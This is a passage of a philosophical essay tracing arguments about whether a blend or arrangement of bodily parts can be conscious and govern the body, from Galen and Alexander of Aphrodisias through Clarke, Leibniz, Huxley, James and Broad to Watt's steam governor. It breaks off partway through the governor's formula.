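Galen of Pergamum, who treated several Roman emperors, asked what a compound can have that its ingredients lack. He did so in *On the Elements according to Hippocrates*, while arguing against the atomists. Kupreeva, in *Galen's Theory of Elements*, notes that he called his theory both Hippocratic and Aristotelian, and that scholars have questioned only its connection with Hippocrates. Caston translates the main argument, which has these steps:

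1. If the ingredients of a compound stay as they were, the compound has no property of a kind that they lacked.
2. The ability to sense differs in kind from shape, weight, hardness, color, flavor and smell.
3. So ingredients that cannot sense, and that never change, cannot make up a body that senses.
4. But some bodies do sense.
5. So either some elements can already sense, or elements that cannot sense are able to change.

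Galen illustrates the first premise with a house of stones, bricks, planks and tiles. The house is hard, heavy and colored because its materials are. Its size and shape can differ from theirs, since square bricks can make a long house, but the bricks also have a size and a shape. Similarly, two triangles can make a square, and two semicircles can make a circle. Combining shapes can produce a new shape, but never a property of another kind.

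In the *Phaedo*, Socrates made a similar claim about every composite, and Caston treats Galen's argument as an ancient rebuttal. Galen would accept what Socrates said about a house, or about a heap of wheat, barley, chickpeas and beans. But he argued that earth, water, air and fire alter one another when they blend, and that a body resulting from many such alterations may be able to do something of a new kind.

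The principle about unchanging ingredients is less secure than the example of the house suggests. Two strings do not alter one another, and neither forms an interval by itself, yet together they form a fifth. If Galen insisted that an interval is the same kind of thing as a pitch, an atomist could say that sensation is the same kind of thing as the arrangement and motion of atoms. Lucretius says something like this in his second book, where he argues that sensation cannot exist until the right elements have come together and begun certain "vital motions". He also mocks the idea that the elements themselves can sense, imagining atoms that laugh, weep, discuss the composition of the world and wonder what elements they consist of.

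It is also unclear how much alteration explains. Galen compares the change from insentient to sentient with the gradual change from black to white, but black and white are both colors, and he has just insisted that sensation differs in kind from every other property of bodies. He shows at most that his argument against the atomists does not apply to elements that change, and he does not explain why their changes should ever produce sensation.

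Galen says only that some elements clearly cannot sense, and leaves open whether any can. Caston thinks Galen should have concluded that sensation emerges, because Galen believed that regimen and surroundings affect people's intelligence but did not think people could become cleverer by taking in more of a sentient substance. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a good diet might instead improve the arrangement of sentient matter already present. Devinant (2017) observes in *Τι κατὰ γένος ἕτερον. L'idée d'émergence dans le De elementis de Galien* that scholars regularly compare Galen's view with the modern notion of emergence but interpret the parallel differently.

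### The soul as the body's slave

Galen also wrote an essay called *That the Powers of the Soul Follow the Temperaments of the Body*, in which a "temperament" is a krasis, or blend. Much of his evidence is medical. Wine relieves distress, and excess bile can make a patient delirious or melancholy. He asks why, if Plato was right that the rational soul is immortal, it leaves the body when someone drinks hemlock, as Socrates did.

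These cases show that changes in the body can change the soul, but not that the body fixes every state of the soul. A dualist can accept them, and in the *Phaedo* Socrates himself says that a soul relying on the senses becomes dizzy, as if drunk. Drunk and feverish patients do make the stronger claim, supervenience, more plausible, because a separate soul ought to be harder to disturb.

Galen sometimes calls the soul the body's slave, although Plato had called it the body's master. Taken literally, this would leave the soul very little power to direct anything. Caston regards it as a rhetorical flourish, meaning only that the soul's powers follow from the blend. Such a flourish would fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of Galen as an extremely adversarial author in a highly competitive and rhetorical culture.

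More seriously, Galen contradicts himself. Through most of the essay he argues, as the title suggests, that the soul is a power that follows from the body's blend. But he also discusses Andronicus of Rhodes, the editor of Aristotle's works, who had said that the soul is either a blend or a power that follows from one. Galen praises him for speaking plainly but objects to the word "power". In that passage Galen takes the soul to be simply the blend, as Simmias did.

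Geoffrey Lloyd, who analyzed the rhetoric of Galen's essay and what Caston calls its poor arguments, pointed out that "follow" can describe many different relations between soul and body, and he thought Galen used the whole range. Caston settles on supervenience as the most charitable reading, because it is a weaker claim than saying the body causes the soul's states. Caston grants that Galen may just have wavered, since Galen often said he had no certain knowledge of what the soul is.

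### Alexander's power that arises on a blend

Alexander took up the part of Andronicus's definition that Galen had rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias* (2003) reports that he held an endowed chair of philosophy, for which he thanked the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla in a work written between 198 and 209. In *On the Soul*, quoted in *Sixteenth-Century Pharmacology and the Controversy between Reductionism and Emergentism*, he says the soul is "not a balance, but the power" that arises from a balance. The power cannot exist without the balance but is distinct from it.

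Alexander found the same pattern throughout nature. In his account, fire is light because it is hot and dry, and it rises because it is light. Mixed drugs often have powers that are neither those of any single ingredient nor a combination of the ingredients' powers. Plants have powers that simpler blends lack, animals add awareness, and human beings add reason. Galen often mentions a "fourfold drug", and Caston attributes the likeness between the two men partly to their education, since Galen had attended the lectures of a philosopher who also taught one of Alexander's teachers.

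Alexander held that the body determines what kind of soul an animal has. According to a text in a collection attributed to him, souls do not fashion the shapes of animals, and differences between souls follow from differences in bodily structure. But once the soul exists, it moves the body. A desire, perception or thought makes the muscles around the heart expand or contract, and the body only strengthens or weakens the effects farther from the heart.

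Alexander's view directly answers Socrates, because it allows a composite to do things its components cannot. It also gives the ruler more unity than Lucretius could, since in Alexander's theory of mixture the powers of the ingredients merge into a single new one. But both points depend on blends having such new powers, and his example of drugs does not show that they do.

Suppose a doctor tries four ingredients separately on a swelling, and they reduce it by 0, 0, 1 and 1 millimeters. An ointment made from all four reduces it by 6. Alexander might attribute the 4 millimeters beyond the sum of the separate effects to a new power of the ointment. But perhaps one ingredient is wax, which does nothing alone but keeps the others on the skin for longer. The ingredients' own powers would then account for all 6 millimeters, once the doctor allowed for their effects on one another. The same doubt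 applies to any real drug whose power exceeds the sum of its ingredients' separate effects, and ancient doctors had no good way to settle it.

Paul Moraux, a historian of ancient Aristotelianism, concluded that Alexander had turned the soul into a mechanical result of the blend and taken away its power to cause movement. Caston replies that this is Moraux's own inference and that it conflicts with what Alexander explicitly says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Caston and describes the soul in Alexander's theory as a causal power that emerges in the mixture. Caston is right about what Alexander believed, but Moraux's inference may still be a fair criticism of the theory, because Alexander asserts that the new power exists without showing that the blend's other powers could not account for what it does.

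### Following the blend and directing the body

James Hankinson, another scholar of Galen, wondered how people could initiate actions as rational agents if all their mental powers are consequences of the body. He took Galen to mean that physical states cause mental ones. Caston answers that if the powers of the soul merely supervene on the blend, a person can still act because of a rational power. The blend fixes which powers the person has, and those powers can direct the body.

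The two claims are at least consistent, since a soul could be a slave in Galen's sense and still be a master in Plato's. A sober dinner guest might judge it best to keep quiet, and do so. After several cups of wine, he might judge it best to insult his host, and do that. Each time, his bodily blend fixes his judgment, and his judgment controls what he says.

A judgment can also affect later blends. The guest's present thoughts follow from the present state of his body, but if he knows how wine affects him and refuses the first cup, his later judgments will follow from a blend he helped to choose. Galen's interest in regimen makes most sense on this view, since there would be little point in advising people how to live if their decisions could not alter their bodies, and through their bodies their characters.

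None of this proves that the judgment itself has any effect. Caston's reading gives the soul a directing power of its own only if the blend's ordinary powers are not enough to keep the sober guest quiet. Alexander thinks they are not enough, but Galen never says so in the passages Caston discusses, and wine and illness would have the same effects if they were.

Caston's answer also does not address part of Hankinson's worry. Even if the guest's judgment has a power of its own, the state of his body determined what he would judge. He may have helped cause that state by an earlier decision, but an earlier state of his body determined that decision too, and so on back to a time before he could make decisions.

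## The missing tuner and thinking matter, from Plotinus to Leibniz

A harmony theorist has to explain how the body gets tuned. Simmias never did, and Plotinus, who founded Neoplatonism in the third century AD, thought this was the theory's most serious fault. He argued that a lyre needs a musician to tune it, so a soul that was only a tuning of the body would need another soul to produce it. By the early eighteenth century, critics of materialism were asking whether any arrangement of matter could be conscious, however it had come about.

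### A lyre needs a musician

Plotinus, in *Enneads*, repeats several objections that Plato and Aristotle had already made, and then adds one that he calls the weightiest. Set out as a regress, it runs:

1. Neither strings nor bodies can put themselves in tune.
2. So anything in tune owes its tuning to something else, which already has the principle it tunes by, as a musician does.
3. For a living body, this can only be a soul.
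4. If every soul is a tuning, then the soul that tuned this body is the tuning of some other body, and yet another soul must have tuned that one.
5. So either the series of tuners never ends, or some soul is not a tuning.

Plotinus himself takes only the first step back, from the soul to the soul before it. He also complains that the theory makes soul depend on order, when order ought to depend on soul, and that it leaves the order to arise by accident.

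Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that *some* soul is not a tuning. Your soul could still be one, if a god or your parents tuned your body. An endless series of tuners is also not obviously absurd. Aristotle thought that animals had always existed. On that view, every parent had parents of its own, and each could have passed on a well-blended body without a first tuner.

The most natural reply is that bodies, unlike lyres, tune themselves. An overheated body sweats, cut skin closes, and an embryo forms its organs without anyone adjusting them. Even a string can partly keep itself in tune. The upper string in the earlier example sounds at 300 cycles per second under a tension of 90 newtons. On a peg, it loses tension as it gradually stretches. If it instead runs over a pulley to a hanging weight of about 9.2 kilograms, the weight sinks as the string stretches, and the tension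 stays at 90 newtons. The pitch hardly changes, so no musician has to retune the string.

But somebody chose the weight. A weight of 8.7 kilograms would have held the string just as steadily but out of tune, at about 292 cycles per second. Self-regulation explains how a body keeps a proportion, but Plotinus can still ask where the proportion came from. He saw only two possible answers, soul and accident. Natural selection is a third, since bodies that regulated themselves slightly better could leave more offspring without anything knowing the right proportion in advance.

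Plotinus would also have denied that growth and healing are the body's own work. The Center for the Study of World Religions' *The Use of the Plotinian Soul Today* (2024) explains that he attributed them to a vegetative power of the soul, which is immaterial and unconscious and looks after the body by a kind of "knowing without thinking". This power would form blood cells and grow hair, for example. So for Plotinus, a body that heals itself has a soul at work in it. This is consistent, but it gives Simmias no reason to change his mind, because he would say the blend does the same healing.

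The tuner argument also has little to do with ruling. A musician who tunes a lyre in the morning can be miles away when someone plays it at night. Even if Plotinus is right about where a body's order comes from, what directs the body afterwards is a separate question.

### The melody and the player

Elsewhere, Plotinus used the musical comparison for his own theory. He held that a form acts by its mere presence and that nothing affects it in return, so the principle of growth makes a plant grow without growing itself. In Stephen MacKenna's translation, it is "as if Melody itself plucked the strings". The causes that start a movement are like the musician, and the strings are what moves, but the melody determines what the musician can play. Guthrie's translation has "harmony" instead of "Melody". In both translations, the musical pattern comes first and controls the strings, whereas Simmias's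 tuning depended on them.

In *De opificio hominis*, the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa compares the whole body to an instrument and the mind to its player. *Simmias' Objection to Socrates in the Phaedo*, a study of these later responses, calls his account perhaps the most detailed treatment of the analogy. Gregory uses it to answer people who located the mind in the heart or the brain because injury or drink affecting that organ disturbs thought. He replies that the mind cannot act through a damaged part, just as an excellent flute player cannot play a broken flute. He thinks the mind is in contact with every part of the body, in a way nobody can describe.

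This is a good answer to the evidence from illness that had impressed Galen, as long as illness only prevents the mind from acting, but it works less well when the body changes what someone decides. A cracked flute may spoil a tune without changing which tune the player prefers, but wine can change what a drinker thinks best.

### Aquinas on people who keep their temper

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas returned to the soul's command of the body. His *Summa contra Gentiles* deals first with Galen's view that the soul is a temperament, or blend, and then with the view that it is a harmony. The argument about ruling is almost the same in both chapters:

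1. People's temperaments make some of them more prone to anger or desire than others.
2. Some of the people who are most prone to these passions nevertheless hold back, because something keeps the passions in check.
3. The temperament that produces a passion does not also check it.
4. A harmony can no more move the body, rule it or curb its passions than a temperament can.
5. So the soul, which does these things, is neither.

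Aquinas improves on the *Phaedo*'s example of the thirsty man by choosing a lasting trait. A hot-tempered person who stays calm for years is resisting a tendency of their own constitution. But the third step has the same gap as Socrates' argument, because another condition of the same body, such as a habit formed by training, could be restraining the person.

He also had a separate reason to think that a blend could not move an animal. A blended body, he says, would follow its predominant element and always move downwards, yet animals move in every direction. This assumes that a mixture can only move as its heaviest ingredient tends to. But parts that press against one another can lift a body that would fall if left alone. A person climbing stairs stays heavy, but their legs push down on each step with more force than their weight, and the step pushes back.

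Much of the rest comes from Aristotle, including the comparison with health and the objection that there would be too many souls. Aquinas adds that every mixed body has a harmony, so the theory would seem to imply that a lump of bronze has a soul. Simmias could answer that only one kind of harmony is a soul, just as only some pairs of strings make a fifth.

Aquinas also explains where Galen went wrong. In anger, he says, the blend disposes a person to the passion and accounts for its material side, such as the heat of the blood. The soul is the principal cause and accounts for the desire for revenge. This explains how temperament could affect character without being the soul, but it doesn't prove that the desire for revenge is more than another state of the body. For that, Aquinas relies on his claim that even digestion and growth exceed the powers of the elements.

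In the next chapter, he argues that the soul is not a body, using a regress much like the one Nemesius had repeated against the Stoics. He ends the regress with something indivisible. The dispute about whether matter can think later centered on the need for an indivisible subject.

### Clarke's scattered particles

John Locke suggested in 1690 that God might be able to give the power of thought to suitably arranged matter. In 1706 the scholar Henry Dodwell argued from the Bible that the soul would die with the body unless God intervened, as Vailati (2010) explains in *From Four Defences of a Letter to Mr. Dodwell*. Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and member of Isaac Newton's circle, replied with an argument that the soul is immaterial. Anthony Collins, a wealthy freethinker and friend of Locke's, attacked Clarke's argument. Their exchange ran until 1708 and filled more than 400 pages.

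The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes Clarke's opening thought experiment. Three hundred particles, each a mile from the next, obviously do not make up one conscious being. If they were brought together until they touched, they would still be three hundred distinct things, so Clarke asks how any arrangement could make them one conscious being. Even if each particle were conscious, there would be three hundred consciousnesses, not one.

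Clarke supported this with a classification of everything that people call a property:

| Class | Clarke's examples | Clarke's account |
|---|---|---|
| Real qualities | Size, motion, consciousness | They belong to the thing itself |
| Effects on something else | Heat, light, taste, sound | They belong to the thing in which the effect occurs |
| Mere names | Magnetism, electrical attraction, gravity | They are words for the effects of certain motions |

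He thought that a real quality of a material whole had to be a sum of qualities of the same sort in its parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. Consciousness, he argued, is real but isn't a sum of little consciousnesses, so it must belong to something without parts. Since all matter has parts, that thing must be an immaterial soul.

Attfield (1977), in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*, finds a premise similar to Clarke's in Socrates' claim that a composite can never be in a different state from its elements. Clarke's premise is more exact because it requires the whole's qualities to be of the *same sort* as the parts' qualities. *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008) emphasizes that Clarke and Collins agreed that matter always has distinct parts. They disagreed about what organizing those parts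 could achieve.

### The rose, the eye and the instrument

Collins answered that many wholes around us have powers that their parts lack. A rose can produce a sweet scent in us, though none of its particles can do so alone. Clarke put the scent in his second class, as something that exists only in the person smelling it. Collins objected that he had meant the power in the rose that causes the scent, which depends on how its particles are organized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clarke had no good reply. That seems right, since a sensation in someone's mind cannot be what makes a rose different from a heap of the same particles.

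The eye is a better example for Collins because it shows how organization differs from size. However you cut up an eye, the pieces all have size, and their total size is the same as before. But if even a small part of the eye's structure is altered, the eye may no longer contribute to sight. Clarke had to call the eye's power a fiction, though he wavered about this.

Collins also accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance. In the passage that Barham and Keck reproduce in *Does Matter Think?*, he pointed out that Clarke had listed the kinds of power he knew of without proving that there could be no others. Different particles might have different powers, which together produce a power unlike any of them. The parts' powers would cause the new one, so it would not be an effect without a cause. Galen had defended new properties by saying that elements alter one another when they blend, but Collins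 needed only parts that work together, like those of a clock.

Clarke could have replied that a clock's timekeeping is just the motion of its wheels, as he did about a musical instrument. Collins had argued that an instrument's power to make a harmonious sound is not a sum of similar powers in its parts. According to Attfield, Clarke answered that harmony is sound in the listener's mind and motion in the instrument, so it consists of more sounds or more motions. For example, the two strings tuned a fifth apart vibrate at 200 and 300 cycles per second. Their combined vibration repeats 100 times a second, which is true of neither string alone, but it is still a motion made up of two other motions.

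Collins then distinguished two meanings of "the same sort". A ball is round although its parts are not, so its roundness is not the sum of any roundness in the parts. But roundness is a shape, and the parts have shapes too. Collins granted that the powers of wholes are always of the same *general* kind as those of their parts. He suggested that consciousness was a particular kind of motion, and could therefore arise from motions that were not conscious.

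In response, Clarke asked why anyone should believe that consciousness is a kind of motion. Geometers can show how a circle follows from its arcs. For example, if every point on two arcs satisfies x² + y² = 25, and the arcs together go all the way round, they form a circle of radius 5. Collins had no comparable demonstration for consciousness.

### How good was Collins's case?

I think this was Clarke's strongest point in the whole exchange, because Collins never resolved a dilemma that his examples raised. If a clock's powers follow from the shapes, motions and arrangement of its parts, they are a model for consciousness only if consciousness follows from such things too, and nobody had shown that it does. If the clock's powers don't follow from these things, Collins had to say what else produced them.

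Clarke also had a point about unity. If one person hears only the lower string and another hears only the upper, neither hears a fifth, even if they sit side by side. Collins could say that they need to communicate, not just to touch, and that a brain's parts do communicate. That reply weakens the thought experiment with the particles, which leaves communication out. But if one listener sings their note to the other, the fifth is heard by a single person, and Clarke would ask what makes a brain a single listener.

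Clarke's own theory made this harder to answer than he realized. He believed that the soul must be extended in space, since it could not otherwise move the body. Collins replied that anything extended has parts, at least for God, so Clarke's soul should be no more capable of thought than matter is. If God can make an extended soul that nothing divides, he could make such matter too. Clarke compared the soul to space, whose parts cannot be separated, but Attfield considers this little help, since a thing whose parts cannot be separated still has parts.

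Scholars still disagree about whether Clarke or Collins won. Marleen Rozemond, whose *Can Matter Think?* examines Collins's claim that consciousness emerges, thinks he gave up the essential point when he accepted the general version of Clarke's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result a stand-off, partly because Collins followed Locke in thinking that God could make matter produce something of a different kind. That defense keeps thinking matter possible but makes it depend on God's power, whereas Collins had wanted it to be an ordinary fact about how matter is organized.

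Attfield suggests a solution that neither man adopted. Clarke's principle holds for the weight of a horse and cart, but a horse's power to run doesn't come from powers to run in its nerves and muscles. Clarke could keep the principle for mere aggregates and accept that organisms are individuals with powers of their own. Consciousness could then belong to the whole animal without an immaterial soul. This is attractive, but calling an animal an individual doesn't explain how its parts produce a conscious individual. Uzgalis adds that later chemistry and biology have shown how many properties depend on organization, which counts against Clarke's general principle more than against his doubts about consciousness.

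On the question of ruling, Collins held that a person is as much a "necessary agent" as a clock. "The Appearances of Good and Evil" determine what a person does, just as a weight or spring determines what a clock does. This is close to Socrates' explanation that he stayed in prison because he thought it best, except that Collins took such an opinion to be a state of matter with earlier causes. Clarke later objected that something whose acts are all necessary is not an agent, and that motives are only occasions on which a self-moving power acts. His objection would apply equally to an indivisible soul whose motives determined its choices, so being indivisible is not enough to make something an agent in his sense.

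### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the best-known version of the doubt about matter in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714). He asks us to imagine a machine built to think and perceive, enlarged until we could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* describes his main target as the idea that perception and consciousness can be explained mechanically, in terms of shapes and motions.

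Failing to see something among the parts doesn't show that the parts cannot explain it. A visitor to a lyre the size of a house would see two strings swinging but not the musical interval between them. If the visitor counted three swings of one string for every two of the other, they could work out that the strings were a fifth apart. But nobody could tell the visitor what to count to find a perception, so Leibniz's mill still supports the weaker claim that a description of shapes and motions can leave perception unexplained.

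Leibniz needed a further premise to conclude that perception is not material. In the preface to his *New Essays*, where he also uses the mill, he argues that God would not create arbitrary and inexplicable connections in nature. Without that premise, a materialist can say that the explanation exists but we haven't found it, much as Collins said of Clarke's list of powers.

The mill argument proves even less about unity. In a letter of 1702, Leibniz defined perception as the expression of many things in something simple. In the *Monadology*, he says that simple substances have qualities although they have no parts, and that nothing can enter them from outside. If perception is defined as it is in the letter, it follows that no machine with parts can perceive, and we don't need to imagine going inside the mill to know this. A materialist who thinks that many parts can jointly perceive one thing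 will reject the definition.

Control is a separate question. If the enlarged machine refused a drink, a visitor walking through it might find a stronger mechanism holding back a weaker one, as in the earlier example of thirst and inhibition. That would explain the refusal completely. To show that a machine could not govern itself, Leibniz would have needed to describe something it did that parts pushing on one another could not cause.

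He might answer that one mechanism does not really govern another merely by stopping it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that he thought minds have *appetitions*, or tendencies, as well as perceptions, and that only rational souls tend to do what they judge best overall. Such a tendency depends on perceiving the alternatives. So if the mill cannot perceive, it cannot govern itself by judgment, however well its mechanisms restrain one another.

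But Leibniz did not think a judgment moves the body either. In his system, God arranged from the beginning for souls and bodies to agree, and bodies behave as they would if there were no souls. When an indivisible mind decides to refuse the drink, the arm pushes the cup away because of earlier motions in the body.

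## Automata, emergence and governors, 1843 to 1974

In the nineteenth century the biologist T. H. Huxley agreed with Leibniz that minds do not move bodies, but he argued from physiology. Some of his critics replied that evolution could not have produced a powerless mind that fits the body's needs so well. Others thought that living things have powers nobody could predict from their ingredients, an idea that grew out of a distinction John Stuart Mill published in 1843.

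### Causes that add up

Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, distinguished two ways causes act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would be if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill called this the *composition of causes*, because the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He counted subtraction as a kind of addition. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but each has had its full effect.

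Chemical effects do not add up in this way. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and sugar of lead does not taste like acetic acid and lead combined. Mill called the laws of such combinations *heteropathic*. *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer, 2025) notes that George Henry Lewes coined the word "emergent" in 1875. It became the usual name for such effects. Mill thought living things produced many of them. However much we knew about gelatin and fibrin, he said, we could never predict that a tongue made of them could taste.

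The man who refuses a drink because an inhibition of 7 outweighs a thirst of 5 is like the reservoir, in that his thirst and his inhibition both have their full effect. Heteropathic laws would allow a more dramatic kind of self-control, since Mill thought the laws of organized bodies could counteract some of the laws their materials otherwise obey. Aristotle had claimed much the same about the soul of a plant.

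But effects can fail to add up without any new law. If the tension of the lower string in the earlier example rises by 50 newtons, from 40 to 90, its frequency rises from 200 cycles per second to 300. A further 50 newtons raises it only to about 374. The same square-root formula covers both changes. Mill could correctly reply that the tensions still add up, but then his distinction depends on which effect one measures.

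### Huxley's frog and Mesnet's sergeant

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) began his case for a powerless mind with a frog that had lost the front part of its brain. It could still hop and swim, and it croaked whenever someone stroked a certain part of its back. Huxley assumed it was unconscious.

He then described a French sergeant with a brain injury, whom a doctor named Mesnet had studied. Every few weeks, for 15 to 30 hours, the man stopped reacting to pins, noises and smells, and drank vinegar as readily as water. He could still dress, smoke and sing three songs perfectly. Once, while he was writing a letter, Mesnet pulled the sheets away one after another, so that the last had only his signature on it. The sergeant went through the motions of rereading this page and made corrections where the words on the missing sheets would have been.

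Huxley compared the nerve impulse that starts a learned song to the touch on the stop that starts a wound-up musical box. He concluded that people and animals are "conscious automata". He thought changes in the brain cause feelings, but saw no evidence that feelings ever cause movement. In his view, the feeling of willing something is only a sign of the brain state that produces the action, and it affects the body no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive. He still considered people free in the way a greyhound off its leash is free, since nothing prevents it from doing what it wants.

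Shadworth Hodgson, another supporter of this view, compared mental life to a melody, whose notes follow one another without causing one another. Simmias had used a tuning rather than a melody. Caston adds that a melody is an imperfect example of something powerless, because musicians change how they play in response to what they hear. A player piano would be a better example for Hodgson, because it doesn't respond to the sound it makes.

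If the frog and the sergeant were unconscious, they show that complicated behavior can happen without consciousness. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if he was, consciousness may still affect behavior when it is present, just as light helps people who can find their way around their own homes in the dark. The sergeant also made mistakes that a conscious person would not make, such as drinking vinegar and correcting a blank page. The case doesn't show whether consciousness would have prevented these mistakes or whether the injury had damaged other abilities too.

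The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes epiphenomenalism as a theory of last resort, for people who accept physical completeness but cannot believe that the mind is physical. Huxley's cases made the view more vivid, but people held it mainly because of these two beliefs.

### James on pleasure and pain

William James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), compared consciousness in Huxley's theory to a ship's passenger who may stay on board but may not touch the helm. His best-known argument against the theory runs:

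1. Pleasure generally goes with what benefits an animal, such as eating when hungry, and pain with what harms it, such as burns.
2. If pleasure and pain affect behavior, natural selection explains this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes.
3. If they affect nothing, selection cannot favor one pairing over another. Burning might just as well be delightful, and breathing agonizing.
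4. The match would then be an unexplained coincidence.
5. So pleasure and pain probably affect behavior.

James knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. He quoted a physiologist's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

The argument is better than the claim that consciousness must be useful because it evolved, since evolution also preserves by-products. Blood, for example, is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, whether or not the color helps the animal. An epiphenomenalist can say that selection favored certain brain events and that feelings came with them, but this does not explain why they were the *right* feelings.

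The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer the epiphenomenalist could give. Some nerve events register a stimulus, while others, in a reward system, make the animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Both kinds affect behavior, so selection can link the taste of ripe fruit with repetition and the sensation of a burn with avoidance. If "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling accompanies the events that promote repetition, pleasure will generally accompany beneficial things.

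This works only if those events produce pleasant feelings. If the brain event that made an animal eat again also produced agony, the agony would hurt just as much if we called it "pleasure". So the epiphenomenalist has to accept a basic law connecting reward with pleasant feelings, and natural selection cannot explain that law.

But James makes an equally basic assumption, that agony drives animals away from whatever causes it. If agony made animals approach things, selection would have attached it to food. He could say that agony repels by its nature, which is hard to deny when one is in pain. That would be a good reason to reject epiphenomenalism, but it rests on what pain is like, not on evolution.

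The argument does not refute the harmony theory, which holds that pain is a state of the body and not a product of it. Such a state can have effects, so natural selection can act on it.

James also thought that the human brain was so sensitive to small influences that, left to itself, it would behave almost at random. In his view, consciousness biases the outcome through attention, which strengthens some images and urges and weakens others but adds no new ones. For example, a man whose thirst had a strength of 5 and whose inhibition had a strength of 3 would drink unless attention raised the inhibition above 5.

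James's example is a drunkard with a glass in front of him. The drunkard can tell himself that the drink is only beer, that it is medicine, or that today is the Fourth of July. He resists if he holds on to the thought that drinking it would be drunkenness.

A materialist may say that attention follows the strongest activity in the nerves. James answered that people often struggle against their strongest automatic tendencies, as when they try to get rid of a tedious tune. But several weaker tendencies can together outweigh the strongest one, so his answer has the same gap as Socrates' argument about thirst. James also admitted that his premise that the brain needs help was weak, since better knowledge might show that an unstable brain acts appropriately, on average, by itself.

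### Broad's archangel

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked what anyone could deduce about a whole from its parts, whereas Mill had asked whether the parts' effects add up. To predict how a whole behaves, he said, we need to know how its parts behave separately and how their behavior combines. For example, two taps that deliver 10 and 6 liters a minute separately may deliver less than 16 together, because they draw on the same pipe. We can predict the behavior of a new clock only because we have already learned from other machines how springs and wheels work together.

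Silver chloride seemed to be different. As far as Broad knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn how it behaves. He defined the characteristic behavior of a whole, made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R, as *emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C separately and in wholes with other arrangements.

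Such behavior still supervenes on the parts and their arrangement. Galen had suggested something similar about blended elements, but he had no comparable test for what counts as new.

Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is not emergent, the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia, its solubility in water and the changes it causes in the human nose and nerves. But he could never deduce what ammonia smells like, or that it has a smell at all. Broad concluded that the laws connecting matter with smells and colors are certainly emergent, whether smells and colors belong to objects or only seem to. He left open whether any purely physical behavior, such as breathing, is also emergent.

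The smell of ammonia is a poor example of a whole directing its parts. If the archangel could predict every change in the nerves without knowing about the smell, the smell would seem to make no difference to them. A whole governs its parts emergently only if the new law affects how the parts move.

The imaginary extra newton between strings tuned a fifth apart meets that condition, because nobody could predict it from the behaviour of single strings and of pairs tuned to all the other intervals. The emergentists needed a real case like this, and chemistry seemed to supply many.

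### What quantum mechanics explained

In 1992 the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* that the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake. They believed in *configurational forces*, which act only when matter has a certain arrangement. The idea was coherent, but McLaughlin held that advances in science, above all quantum mechanics, had shown it was false.

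Broad's book appeared a year before Schrödinger published his equation for the behavior of electrons. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the equation to two hydrogen atoms. They found that if the electrons have opposite spins, the energy of the pair falls as the atoms approach, reaches a minimum and then rises steeply. Pulling the atoms apart then takes work, so they are bonded. The calculation uses the ordinary electrical forces between electrons and nuclei and adds no force specific to hydrogen molecules.

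The same equation applies to larger molecules. We can't solve it exactly for nearly all of them, but an archangel could. Molecules also show how Broad's test differs from Mill's, because a molecule's energy is not the sum of its separate atoms' energies, yet a general law still predicts it. Mill had hoped that chemists would find laws for predicting compounds, and he was closer to the truth than Broad on this point.

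Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute McLaughlin's history, presenting evidence that philosophical criticism, rather than a conflict with quantum mechanics, brought the movement down in the 1920s and 1930s. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, claims that quantum chemistry supports emergence at least as well as reduction, and that a molecule can influence its own particles. Eric Scerri, another philosopher of chemistry, finds this claim "rather extravagant".

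Whatever ended the movement, the explanation of bonding removed its main example. It also showed the risk of concluding that nobody could ever deduce something because nobody can yet. If atoms in molecules need no configurational forces, atoms in brains are less likely to need them. This is still an inference from simpler cases, since nobody has calculated a whole brain's behavior from its particles.

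Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate the angles between the bonds in an ammonia molecule, but the calculation does not explain what it is like to smell ammonia. So the decline of British emergentism gives little support to the view that minds are nothing more than matter, and more to the view that matter moves only as physical forces move it. Anyone who accepts the second view but still thinks that smells and pains are not physical is close to Huxley's position.

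### A steam engine that controls its own speed

Broad remarked that nobody would have thought of explaining living bodies as machines without the example of machines that regulate themselves. A famous one is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used on steam engines from 1788. It works like this:

1. The engine turns an upright shaft, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms.
2. If the engine's load falls, the engine speeds up and the balls swing outward and rise.
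3. The arms move a sliding collar, which partly closes the steam valve.
4. With less steam the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens a little.
5. These adjustments continue until the steam matches the load.

The height of the balls depends only on the speed. Each arm has to support its ball's weight, mg, and also pull the ball inward with a force of mω²r to keep it moving in a circle. Here ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and r is the ball's distance from the shaft. If the arms hang from a point on the shaft's axis, the balls settle at a distance below it of

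h = g/ω²

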